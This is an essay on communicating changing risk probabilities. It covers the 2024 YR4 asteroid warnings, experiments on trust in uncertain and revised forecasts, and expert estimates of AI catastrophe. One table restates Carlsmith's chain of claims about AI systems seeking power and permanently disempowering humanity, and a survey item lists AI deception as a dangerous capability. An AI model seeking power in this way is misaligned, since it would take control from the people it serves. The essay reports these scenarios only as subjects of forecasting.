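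Crossing the threshold did not require anyone to act. The mission planning group met on 5 February, concluded that it was "premature" to recommend any mission, and planned to look again when the asteroid faded from view in late April or May. Borzych reports that NASA thought waiting would have lost little time. But Brent Barbee, who led NASA's study of possible missions, found that a spacecraft would ideally have left in December 2025 to inspect the asteroid before its next pass by Earth in 2028, and said that current technology does not allow such a quick response. In Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses*, a specialist said that deflecting or destroying it was "not infeasible" but would have left no room for error. Waiting was reasonable at 1.3%, because the estimate was likely to fall sharply within weeks, but it carried some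 risk.

### A forecast of the forecast

Astronomers knew that the impact probability would change again, so Farnocchia calculated how it might. He took sample orbits that fitted the observations so far and assumed that telescopes would keep measuring the asteroid's position with errors of about 0.05 arcseconds. For each orbit, he worked out how the impact probability would change as these simulated measurements were added. This gave him a range of possible paths for the estimate, and the chance that it would pass any given level.

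Around the full moon of 12 January, Farnocchia told Fast there was a 70% chance that the estimate would rise above 1%. By the p/q rule, that is possible only if the estimate was already at least 0.7%. Borzych does not give the estimate for that day. The nearest JPL figure is 0.55% on 21 January, and the estimate was presumably lower nine days earlier because it had been rising steadily. An estimate of 0.55% allows at most a 55% chance of rising above 1%, so 70% was too high for the number JPL was publishing.

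A simulation like Farnocchia's should obey the rule automatically, because it draws the same orbits that produce today's estimate. So either the graph dates from slightly later than its place in the review suggests, or Farnocchia was in effect working from a higher probability than JPL's published one. The other centres' figures make the second explanation plausible. The three centres' estimates averaged about 0.8% around 21 January, which would allow a forecast of up to 80%. That same day Farnocchia told NASA he expected the estimate to climb with further refinement. If he meant that better handling of the existing data would raise it on average, JPL's 0.5% was too low on the evidence already available. Carlsmith found the same kind of mismatch in his own 5% estimate.

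The forecast was more accurate about direction than timing. Farnocchia expected the estimate to reach 1% in the second half of February or the first half of March, but it did so on 27 January. Paul Chodas, also at JPL, suggested on 22 January that it might reach 4 or 5% "before (hopefully) dropping to zero," but it peaked at 3.1%. One asteroid cannot show whether such forecasts are calibrated, though a plot on IAWN's website compares the estimate's actual path with the models.

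The forecasts were still useful. They let Fast warn superiors a week before the probability reached the threshold, and on 20 February they gave NASA reason to think that the estimate would not rebound. They also reached the public. In its warning of 29 January, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), IAWN gave the probability as 1.3% and said that by the end of the observing season it could increase to "a couple tens of percent" or, more likely, drop back below 1%. IAWN also said that new information would come until early April 2025, and then again from June 2028.

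The IAWN notice was a clear improvement on the communication of 1998 and 2004. In December 2004, JPL told readers that the Apophis warning would probably go away. IAWN said the same about YR4 and added that the probability might first rise much higher, but it didn't say how likely such a rise was. By the p/q rule, a probability of 1.3% has at most a 6.5% chance of ever reaching 20%, or about one in fifteen. Without that figure, a nervous reader could take "a couple tens of percent" for a likely outcome.

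Officials most feared that the asteroid would fade from view while the estimate was still, say, 5%, because nobody could then improve it for three years, until 2028. On 4 February Farnocchia told IAWN that the estimate would probably drop below 0.1%, but that there was a "non-negligible" possibility that a significant risk would remain when observations ended.

### The 99% and the map

NASA said little at first, partly because it did not want to dramatise an event that would very likely soon look less dangerous. It published its first blog post on 29 January. ESA published more and sooner, and a few news outlets mistakenly thought NASA was not involved. NASA's summaries were also delayed because they needed approval from above, even though the underlying figures were already online. JPL has since suggested that NASA approve a standard set of facts in advance, such as the current probability,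 the Torino level and the dates when the asteroid will be visible.

Richard Moissl of ESA advised European colleagues to be open with reporters about the known facts and to avoid speculation. He also advised them to point out that a 1% chance of impact means a 99% chance of a miss, that the data were still sparse, and that more were coming. IAWN followed the same advice in its notice, giving "almost a 99% probability" that the asteroid would pass safely.

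As the number kept changing and reporters kept asking why, ESA explained on its blog what the percentage was a percentage of. Its experts had calculated 500 places where the asteroid might be on 22 December 2032, and they drew them as a line of points crossing the Earth. At 1.3%, six or seven of the 500 points lie on Earth. A reader who has seen that picture can work out how the percentage changes when better measurements remove points from the ends of the line. Farnocchia later animated the same idea for NASA, and the closing notice printed three stages of the animation, at 1.2%, 3.1% and 0.004%.

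NASA decided against publishing a map of the *risk corridor*, the narrow band along which 2024 YR4 would strike if it hit Earth. It reasoned that such a map leaves out the much larger region of space through which the asteroid would pass harmlessly. On 29 January Lindley Johnson, NASA's former planetary defence officer, asked outside organisations to keep to NASA's messages and said that putting corridors online was premature. IAWN described the corridor only in words: the eastern Pacific, northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa, the Arabian Sea and South Asia.

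An amateur scientist then posted a map online that was based on correct data and fairly accurate for its date. According to Marco Micheli of ESA, a newspaper redrew the corridor on another map so that it ran over several countries that were not on the original, and some smaller newspapers copied the mistake.

The episode supports NASA's worry about maps, but it also counts against the decision not to publish one. The data were public, so somebody was going to draw the corridor, and newspapers had no official version to check it against. The corridor stretched roughly halfway round the Earth, or about 20,000 km, and IAWN expected blast damage up to 50 km from the point of impact. A city directly on the line was in danger if the asteroid hit anywhere along about 100 km of the corridor, or 1/200 of its length. If every part of the corridor was equally likely, that city's risk was about 1 in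 15,000 when the headline figure was 1.3%. People living on the line could have used that number, which was missing from both the words and the amateur's map, and an official map could have included it.

### How good was the coverage?

Borzych concludes that the episode was "generally a public relations success." Most reporting from major and even minor outlets was factual and not sensationalist, apart from a few errors like the redrawn map.

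This verdict warrants caution because NASA was judging its own work, and all 36 people interviewed were scientists, engineers or officials, with no journalists or ordinary readers among them. The review's only count of articles covers 70 major pieces, but its stated result is that they gave substantial credit to NASA, ESA and JPL, not that they were accurate. An independent study would have to sample the stories, check them against the figures at the time, and ask readers what they understood.

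The news coverage gives the verdict some support. At the peak, Scientific American correctly gave the odds as one in 32 and called the prospect of catastrophe relatively slim. When the number fell, Smithsonian Magazine reported ESA's explanation that a rise before the fall was a well understood pattern, and quoted Binzel as "pleasantly surprised" by how quickly it had come down. These reports treated the withdrawal as expected, whereas newspapers in 1998 and 2003 had treated one as a blunder.

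Communication about 2024 YR4 was weakest in its use of superlatives. Farnocchia correctly told Scientific American that the impact probability was the highest yet seen for an asteroid "of this size or larger." The magazine turned this into the claim that 2024 YR4 was the most threatening asteroid "ever forecasted to impact Earth," which was false because Apophis had rated higher on both the Torino and Palermo scales. A year later, the magazine still called 2024 YR4 the most dangerous space rock ever discovered. ESA limited its comparison to "the last 20 years."

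Some headlines were also worded as if NASA had caused the change, such as the Express's "NASA doubles chance of asteroid hitting Earth", which is in Borzych's list of coverage. Even when all the figures in such a story are right, readers can come away thinking that the danger itself has doubled.

### The withdrawal

On 24 February, IAWN gave the chance of impact as 1 in 26,000. IAWN explained in its *Final Notification* (2025) that it had waited after the estimate fell below 1% to be sure the drop was real. It said there was "no significant potential" for an impact in the next century, but did not claim that one was impossible. According to Faggioli and colleagues, the centres formally excluded the 2032 impact on 8 March.

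The notice was worded more carefully than JPL's statement of December 2004, which dismissed all later encounters with Apophis as of no concern. There was still a very small chance that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2047. Astronomers did not rule that out until 2026, and the notice remained true throughout.

### The Moon

After an Earth impact was ruled out, the Moon was still inside the region of possible positions, and the estimate for a lunar impact rose for the same reason the estimate for Earth had. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* put the chance of a lunar impact on 22 December 2032 at 1.7% in February 2025. The estimate was 3.8% after the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid in March. Webb observed it again on 11 May, barely above the noise, and JPL raised the estimate to 4.3% in June.

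That was higher than the estimate for Earth had ever been, but no formal warning followed. IAWN's thresholds apply to Earth, and neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office is instructed to monitor impacts on the Moon. Nobody on the ground would have been in danger, but Micheli and colleagues point out that lunar debris could threaten satellites and astronauts. Many astronomers were excited at the prospect of seeing the crash, according to EarthSky.

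The estimated probability of a Moon impact stayed at about 4% for the next nine months because nobody could see the asteroid. Most people assumed it would not change until 2028, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. But a team of astronomers found two short periods in February 2026 when Webb might just be able to detect the asteroid against a nearly empty patch of sky. Webb detected it on 18 and 26 February, and the eight new position measurements extended the observation arc by about eight months and cut the uncertainty by a factor of 32.

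NASA announced on 5 March 2026 that the asteroid would miss the Moon. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* puts the miss distance at 22,900 km, while Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* gives 21,200 km. Both are right, because the first is measured from the Moon's centre and the second from its surface. The same observations ruled out the possible Earth impact in 2047 and any other in the next hundred years.

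## Experiments on how people take uncertain and revised numbers

NASA's early caution about 2024 YR4 and Yeomans's complaint about withdrawn predictions both relied on guesses about how the public reacts when an uncertain number changes. Psychologists have tested some of these guesses, mostly with unemployment figures, snow forecasts and climate reports. A few studies have also tested messages about AI catastrophe.

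### Ranges and hedges

Many experts fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,122 people. Each read a short text containing one number, which was either the number of people unemployed in the UK, the number of tigers left in India, or how far the world had warmed since 1880. One group saw only the number. Another also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 around an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed. A third saw the number and read that there was some uncertainty and it "could be somewhat higher or lower."

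Everyone then rated their trust in the number and in the writers of the report on a seven-point scale. Average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal hedge. Average trust in the writers was 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, respectively.

The team ran three more online experiments and pooled the data from all four, which had 4,249 participants. They measured each effect as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and trust in its source by 0.03. The 0.03 is indistinguishable from zero. The verbal hedge lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in its source by 0.21.

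Adding the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but only because readers did not notice that it meant the number was uncertain. Doubling the width of the range made little difference. People who disliked immigration trusted a number about migration less in every version, but stating the uncertainty affected them no more than anyone else.

The team also ran a test on the live BBC News website, surveying 1,531 readers of an article on unemployment. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure slightly less certain than those who saw 3.9% alone, but trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist just as much. These readers already trusted the statisticians, rating them 5.28 out of 7 on average, so the result may not hold for a more suspicious audience.

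In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with 10,519 people in twelve countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a 7-point scale, and adding the verbal hedge lowered it by 0.26. Only the hedge lowered trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

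A second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, included a forecast, which is closer to an estimate of AI risk. Some participants read that about 591 people a day would die in the coming week, either with or without a range of 371 to 1,081. The range had no significant effect on trust in the number or its source. The hedge again lowered trust in the number, but not in the people who produced it.

Kerr and colleagues cite one conflicting experiment, in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number. They also found no sign that openness about uncertainty increases trust, as its advocates sometimes hope it will.

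By this evidence, Marsden chose the worst form in 1998 when he wrote that the chance of a collision was "small" without giving a figure. NASA would probably have lost little by giving a range for 2024 YR4 instead of a single figure. The evidence is less helpful for p(doom), because the ranges in these experiments describe how precisely one quantity was measured or modelled, whereas the spread of published p(doom) values mostly reflects disagreement between people. The experiments also did not test ranges so wide that they ruled out almost nothing.

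### Changing a forecast and getting it wrong

*The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) tested a common belief among forecasters, that changing a forecast reduces public trust, and compared this effect with the effect of being wrong. The paper illustrates the belief with a storm in Washington State in October 2016. On a Wednesday, forecasters warned of destructive winds on Saturday. By late Friday they could see that the danger was shrinking, but they did not immediately downgrade the forecast. Saturday was merely windy, and critics across the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

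The participants were psychology students, who advised imaginary schools on whether to close for snow. For each storm, a student saw Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts of Wednesday's snowfall, gave advice, and then learned how much snow had fallen. Students lost 2 points for closing a school and 6 for leaving it open in six inches of snow or more, and they kept some of their remaining points as cash. The forecast changed between Monday and Tuesday in half of the 16 storms that counted. Tuesday's forecast was exactly right for half of the storms with a changed forecast and half of those with an unchanged one, and two inches out for the rest. After each outcome, the students rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale.

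| Experiment | Students | Trust lost when the forecast changed | Trust lost when it was wrong | Trust if it changed and was right | Trust if it stayed the same and was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 3.25 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 162 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 3.29 | 3.10 |
| 3 | 158 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 3.21 | 3.11 |

Being wrong reduced trust more than changing the forecast in all three experiments, with standardised effects of 0.69 to 0.79 for being wrong and 0.24 to 0.61 for changing. A forecaster who expects the new figure to be more accurate should therefore publish it. But the gap was smaller in the third experiment, which made a fairer comparison. In the first two, every error was large enough to affect whether a school should close, but some changes were not. In the third, every change and every error was two inches and crossed the six-inch line, and the difference between the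 last two columns was no longer statistically significant. The third experiment may, however, understate the effect of being wrong, because Monday's figure had been right in half of the wrong forecasts and students may have judged those less harshly.

The students also handled changes sensibly. An extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their own estimate by about 0.8 inches, while an extra inch in Monday's raised it by about 0.1. When the forecast had changed, they expected a wider range of outcomes and became more cautious. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, they closed the school 23% of the time if it had changed from Monday's and 9% of the time if it had not.

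Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, then used forecasts from a real snowstorm in February 2017, with only small alterations. Each of 398 students judged 130 cases, in which the forecast changed by up to eight inches. Errors again reduced trust, with each inch of error raising the odds of a lower trust rating by about 15%. But each inch of change between Monday and Tuesday reduced those odds by about 7%, so the students trusted changing forecasts slightly more. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that a change alerts people to uncertainty and makes them more careful. The result might also differ from those of the earlier experiments because their changes were small and as often up as down, while most of the changes here were upwards and some were large. Across the experiments, errors consistently reduced trust, while changes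 had a small effect that may go either way.

Half of the students in the 2023 experiment also saw the probability of six inches or more of snow. They trusted the forecasts more, lost less trust after errors and made slightly better decisions. Half of the students in the first 2020 experiment also saw probabilities, but they did not benefit. Those probabilities ranged from 30% to 60%, but six inches or more fell half the time regardless of the forecast. This suggests that a probability helps only if it is calibrated, and forecasters of AI catastrophe cannot yet show that theirs are.

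Some of the experiments concern false alarms. Burgeno and Joslyn describe a 2015 experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn in which adding probabilities to warnings preserved trust better than reducing the number of false alarms did, and also made people more likely to follow the warnings. In an earlier study, mammography patients who imagined receiving a false positive for breast cancer reported less trust, and a greater likelihood of delaying their next mammogram, than patients who imagined an accurate result.

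Astronomers usually see a withdrawn asteroid warning as a revision, but a reader who remembers only that an asteroid was going to hit Earth will see it as a false alarm. If the snow results also apply to asteroid warnings, that reader will lose more trust than one who remembers that the chance was 3%. Publishing the probability lets people see that the warning was sound, if they notice the number.

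These studies measured only what psychologists call *calculative* trust, which is confidence in a forecast based on its quality and past performance. *Relational* trust depends on what people think of the forecaster's intentions. Ventura and Peiser lacked relational trust when they suspected the experts of bad faith. Students have little reason to suspect bad faith in a snow forecast from an invented weather service, but people have plenty of reason to suspect it in an estimate of AI risk from a company that sells AI.

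### Readers who expect the trend to go on

*When probabilities change* (Hohle and Teigen, 2019) describes a *trend effect*, in which people expect a forecast probability that has risen to rise again and one that has fallen to fall further.

People tend to expect a revised estimate to keep moving in the same direction. In one of the experiments that first showed this, 62 students in Oslo read that a climate scientist now put the chance of about 3°C of warming by 2100 at 70%. Half read that her previous estimate had been 60%, and the other half that it had been 80%. The students then guessed what her estimate would be in ten years. The first group's guesses averaged 75% and the second group's 62%. About one student in six expected her estimate to stay at 70%.

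If the scientist is calibrated, her current estimate already takes the old evidence into account, so her previous figure should not matter. The expected change in her estimate is zero, and both groups should have averaged 70%. The students' answers would make sense if people change their minds too slowly, so that one revision usually leads to another in the same direction. To test this explanation, the researchers told half of another group, 243 Americans recruited online, that the forecasts came from a computer model. Most people still expected the trend to continue (68% of those who read about a computer and 73% of those who read about a scientist). Augenblick and Rabin's evidence also counts against the explanation, because real forecasters tend to revise too much, which would make a partial reversal more likely. Hohle and Teigen found in 2019 that the effect persisted when people thought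 more carefully about the forecast.

Readers who expect a rising estimate to keep rising would often be right by accident about asteroids, because an estimate that has risen a little usually rises a little more before it drops sharply. But they will overestimate the danger if they don't expect the drop, and they have no reason to expect a similar rise in an estimate of AI risk.

The trend effect also appeared with colours. In another experiment, 78 students read about three mountains, all with a yellow (moderate) landslide risk. Two weeks earlier, one had been yellow, one green and one red. About two thirds of the students expected people living under the formerly green mountain to be more worried than those under the formerly red one. The students had to rank the mountains, so they could not answer that the risks were equal, but if they had considered only the current colour, their rankings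 would have been random. An asteroid that drops from level 3 to level 1 on the Torino Scale may likewise seem safer than one that rises from 0 to 1, though both now have the same rating.

### Words and numbers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means more than 90%, "likely" more than 66%, "unlikely" less than 33% and "very unlikely" less than 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand the words that way. The researchers showed 223 people 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, four of them slightly altered, and asked what probability the writers had in mind. Sixty-five people saw only the sentences, 67 could also open the panel's table of meanings,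 and 91 saw a numerical range printed next to each probability word.

Without printed numbers, 53% of answers fell outside the panel's range, even though half of these readers could look up the table. With printed numbers, 41% of answers fell outside it. Nearly all the misreadings were too close to 50%. A quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The typical reader put "very unlikely" at 33% without numbers and 17% with them, when the panel meant less than 10%. The wording of the sentences may explain some of the confusion at the low end, since one called it very unlikely that heat waves would *not* become more frequent.

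The team later repeated the test in 25 samples and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that people in every sample took the panel's probability words to be closer to 50% than the panel intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that most readers took "very likely" to mean about 70%, and that printing the numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme words.

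In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) compared ways of giving readers the numbers behind probability words. They showed 924 people eight statements from US intelligence reports and asked for the lowest, highest and best estimate of what each statement meant. They then measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if the official range was 5–20% and a reader answered 1–15%, the overlap was 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% when the numbers were in brackets after the word. Putting the numbers in a linked table or in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer helped only a little. Readers rarely look up a table. In the multinational climate survey, they opened it about one time in eight.

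Part of this gain is trivial, because someone who has just read "very unlikely (5–20%)" can copy the numbers into the answer. Even so, many readers in the 2009 experiment gave an answer outside the printed range. It seems that either the words still influenced their answers or they did not believe the authors meant the numbers. Neither study tested whether the numbers change people's decisions, which would be a better measure.

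Defining the words more carefully is unlikely to be enough, because organisations define them differently. "Very unlikely" means below 10% for the IPCC but 5–20% for US intelligence agencies. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several official scales, and "likely" covers 66–100% for the IPCC but 60–90% for NATO. Budescu prefers to base the definitions on how readers use the words. Cut-off points taken from Americans' usage matched about 40% of the answers from Australian and British readers, while the IPCC's cut-off points matched 26%.

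These results are especially relevant to small probabilities. An official who thinks that AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe might call it "very unlikely" to avoid alarming people, but many readers would take that to mean 10% or more. Similarly, the review *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* found that people on average take a "rare" outcome to have a 10% chance. Leaving out the number can make a risk of a few percent sound several times greater than the writer believes it is.

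### Headlines about extinction

Some critics of AI companies argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation, and that this suits the companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments, with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people from the United States and the UK in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about either AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, and those in the two later experiments also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would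 be.

The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, the same headlines also made people think AI more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. Only the second experiment suggested that the headlines distracted people from present harms. People rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily have been chance. In every group of that experiment, people thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

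The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence against the critics' wider claim about the attention of journalists, lawmakers and funders. Someone filling in a survey can rate both dangers highly, but a parliamentary committee with time for only one has to choose. The participants also answered just after reading a few headlines, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage.

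Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines and did not test how people react to different probabilities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey that asked people for their own probabilities. About 180 people came to the event, held at Harvard on 11 March 2026, to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions. Before and after the event, the audience chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies kept developing it largely unimpeded.

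Of those present, 89 answered both times. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using midpoints. This overstates the shift, because the median rose by a whole range even though 61% of people did not change their answer. Twenty-nine people raised their answer and six lowered it, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among people who had heard little about the subject, the average rise was 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their answer and two lowered it.

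The survey had no control group of similar people who answered the same questions twice without hearing the talk, so we can't tell how much of the change in answers the arguments caused. Outside news is unlikely to have moved so many people in about an hour, so something about the event probably did. It may have been the arguments, but people may also have wanted to agree with the speaker and the room, or have thought harder about the question the second time. Forty people answered only before the event, and their views may have moved differently. Newcomers shifted more, as we would expect if the arguments were new to them, but they may also give way more easily to social pressure.

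Even with a control group, the result would apply only to people who chose to attend a talk about extinction and whose median estimate was already 50%. Soares and Kestin also wrote the report on the survey, so the speaker helped measure the effect of the talk. The shift also does not show that the audience's estimates became more accurate.

### Untested

None of these experiments followed people beyond a single session, whereas an estimate of AI risk might rise and fall over months or years. The closest evidence comes from Burgeno and Joslyn's first experiment, in which each invented weather service issued six forecasts in a row that either all changed or all stayed the same. With one exception, the students' trust neither rose nor fell over the six forecasts. But they learned each outcome within minutes. Someone who watches the estimated probability of AI catastrophe go from 5% to 10% and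 then down to 4% may never see an outcome to judge it by.

The snow experiments also left out the reason for each change, so they cannot show whether people react differently to new evidence, a corrected mistake or a new definition of catastrophe. IAWN told the public in 2025 that its estimate might rise and would probably then fall, but these experiments did not test whether such a notice prevents the trend effect or protects trust when the warning ends. The probabilities in the snow experiments also differed from those in most disaster warnings. Where the experiments controlled them exactly, they ranged from 30% to 60%, far above the few percent at which most asteroid warnings have ended.

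Researchers could test much of this fairly easily by sending several thousand people a monthly estimate of AI risk for a year. Some would see the number stay the same, and others would see it rise and then fall. Half of each group would also get a sentence explaining any change, and a further group would get no estimates. At the end, the researchers would give everyone the same new warning and measure who still took it seriously.

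## Expert panels and a weekly forecast of AI catastrophe

Since September 2026, a group of AI models has updated a public estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe every week. Earlier estimates came mostly from individual researchers and from panels of people who all answered the same question. These estimates can change for reasons unrelated to new evidence about AI.

### Six claims multiplied together

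*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the risk into six claims about the years up to 2070. It gives each claim a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so claims 2 to 6 are conditional forecasts. Multiplying the six probabilities gives the chance that all the claims are true.

| Claim | Probability if the earlier claims hold | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, that model what power over people would bring them, and that beat the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy | 65% | 65% |
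| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

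In May 2022, a year after publishing the report, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He did not say which claims he now found more likely. Modest changes could account for the rise, since adding ten percentage points to each of claims 2 to 5 doubles the total to 10.4%. His later essay on predictable updating suggests that at least some of the rise was probably a correction.

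A long chain can also produce far too low an estimate, because someone who is unsure about several likely claims may put each one nearer to 50% than they should. Carlsmith wrote an appendix warning about the hazards of multi-step arguments. His 5% also covers only one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems that people have lost control of seize power. It leaves out catastrophes that people could cause by misusing an obedient system, so if his six figures were right, the whole risk from AI would be at least 5%.

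### Two groups a factor of ten apart

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, according to Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute. Of these, 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the two groups' estimates still differed by roughly a factor of ten after four stages of deliberation with incentives for accuracy. The experts put the probability of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%, which is the figure later studies quote from the tournament.

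Some of the tournament's short-run questions now have answers. According to Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI achieved it in 2025. About 1 in 43 events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 2.3% should happen, so this one miss is weak evidence against the superforecasters.

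Some newer forecasts have also been wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. However, most forecasters were right to expect little effect on economic output or employment so far.

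Todd is one of the forecasters and includes his own misses. In two of them, he predicted much slower progress than occurred. None of these questions was about catastrophe, and a person can be wrong about the speed of AI progress and right about its danger. We need forecasts that link the two to know how much errors about speed matter for estimates of danger.

### Slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs regular waves of surveys with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), made up of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. At today's population, that would be more than 800 million deaths, roughly ten times the toll of the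 Second World War.

The panel also gave forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The overall figures in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Overall |
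|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

An overall estimate should be the average of the conditional ones, weighted by how likely each scenario is. If progress could only be slow or rapid, an overall estimate of 2% by 2050 would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress (0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%). The 2030 figures imply about 24%, and the 2100 figures about 38%. These are rough figures, because progress may fall between slow and rapid, and a group's medians may not be consistent with each other, as one person's estimates should be.

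Even so, readers can see from the conditional forecasts how the number ought to move. As it becomes clear by 2030 how fast AI is progressing, someone with these views should expect their 2% estimate to rise to 5% with a probability of about one in four, and otherwise to fall to 1%. Farnocchia gave NASA the same kind of forecast of how the estimate for 2024 YR4 would change. The question about Todd's misses can also be answered from these figures. If the experts came to think rapid progress as likely as slow, their estimate for 2050 would rise from 2% to 3%, which is far too small an increase to close a tenfold gap.

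The fivefold difference between the scenarios does not mean that slowing AI down would cut the risk fivefold, because worlds in which AI advances slowly may differ in other ways, such as having stricter governments or fewer wars. But the panel's written reasons suggest that speed itself is a cause, since optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether any disaster would reach 10% of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

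### 0.3% or 21.5% by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) came out in the same month that LEAP's experts finished answering, and its estimates were much more alarming. It reports a late-2025 survey of 272 AI experts that used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to late 2030. They rated AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, as the most severe risk, and gave it a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments took no further precautions. That is about 70 times LEAP's 0.3%.

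Most of this gap comes from how catastrophe is defined. The Delphi study counted harm as catastrophic if it meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. One of LEAP's questions also used a $100 billion threshold. Its experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that, if it happened, it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15%. The same experts, in the same survey, therefore gave 0.3% and about 15% for almost the same date, and this 50-fold difference comes entirely from which events they were counting.

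Losing $100 billion is a much more ordinary disaster than losing a tenth of humanity. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. LEAP's median expert expected yearly losses of $25 billion in 2026 and $46 billion in 2031 even if AI progress is slow, which adds up to well over $100 billion in five years. Only part of that would be due to AI, but it shows that $100 billion is a low threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the entries on their scale may not be equivalent, and that different wording could move individual risks above or below 10%.

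The two studies also summarised answers differently. LEAP reports medians, while the Delphi figures are averages, which a few very high answers can pull up. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the average was 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%.

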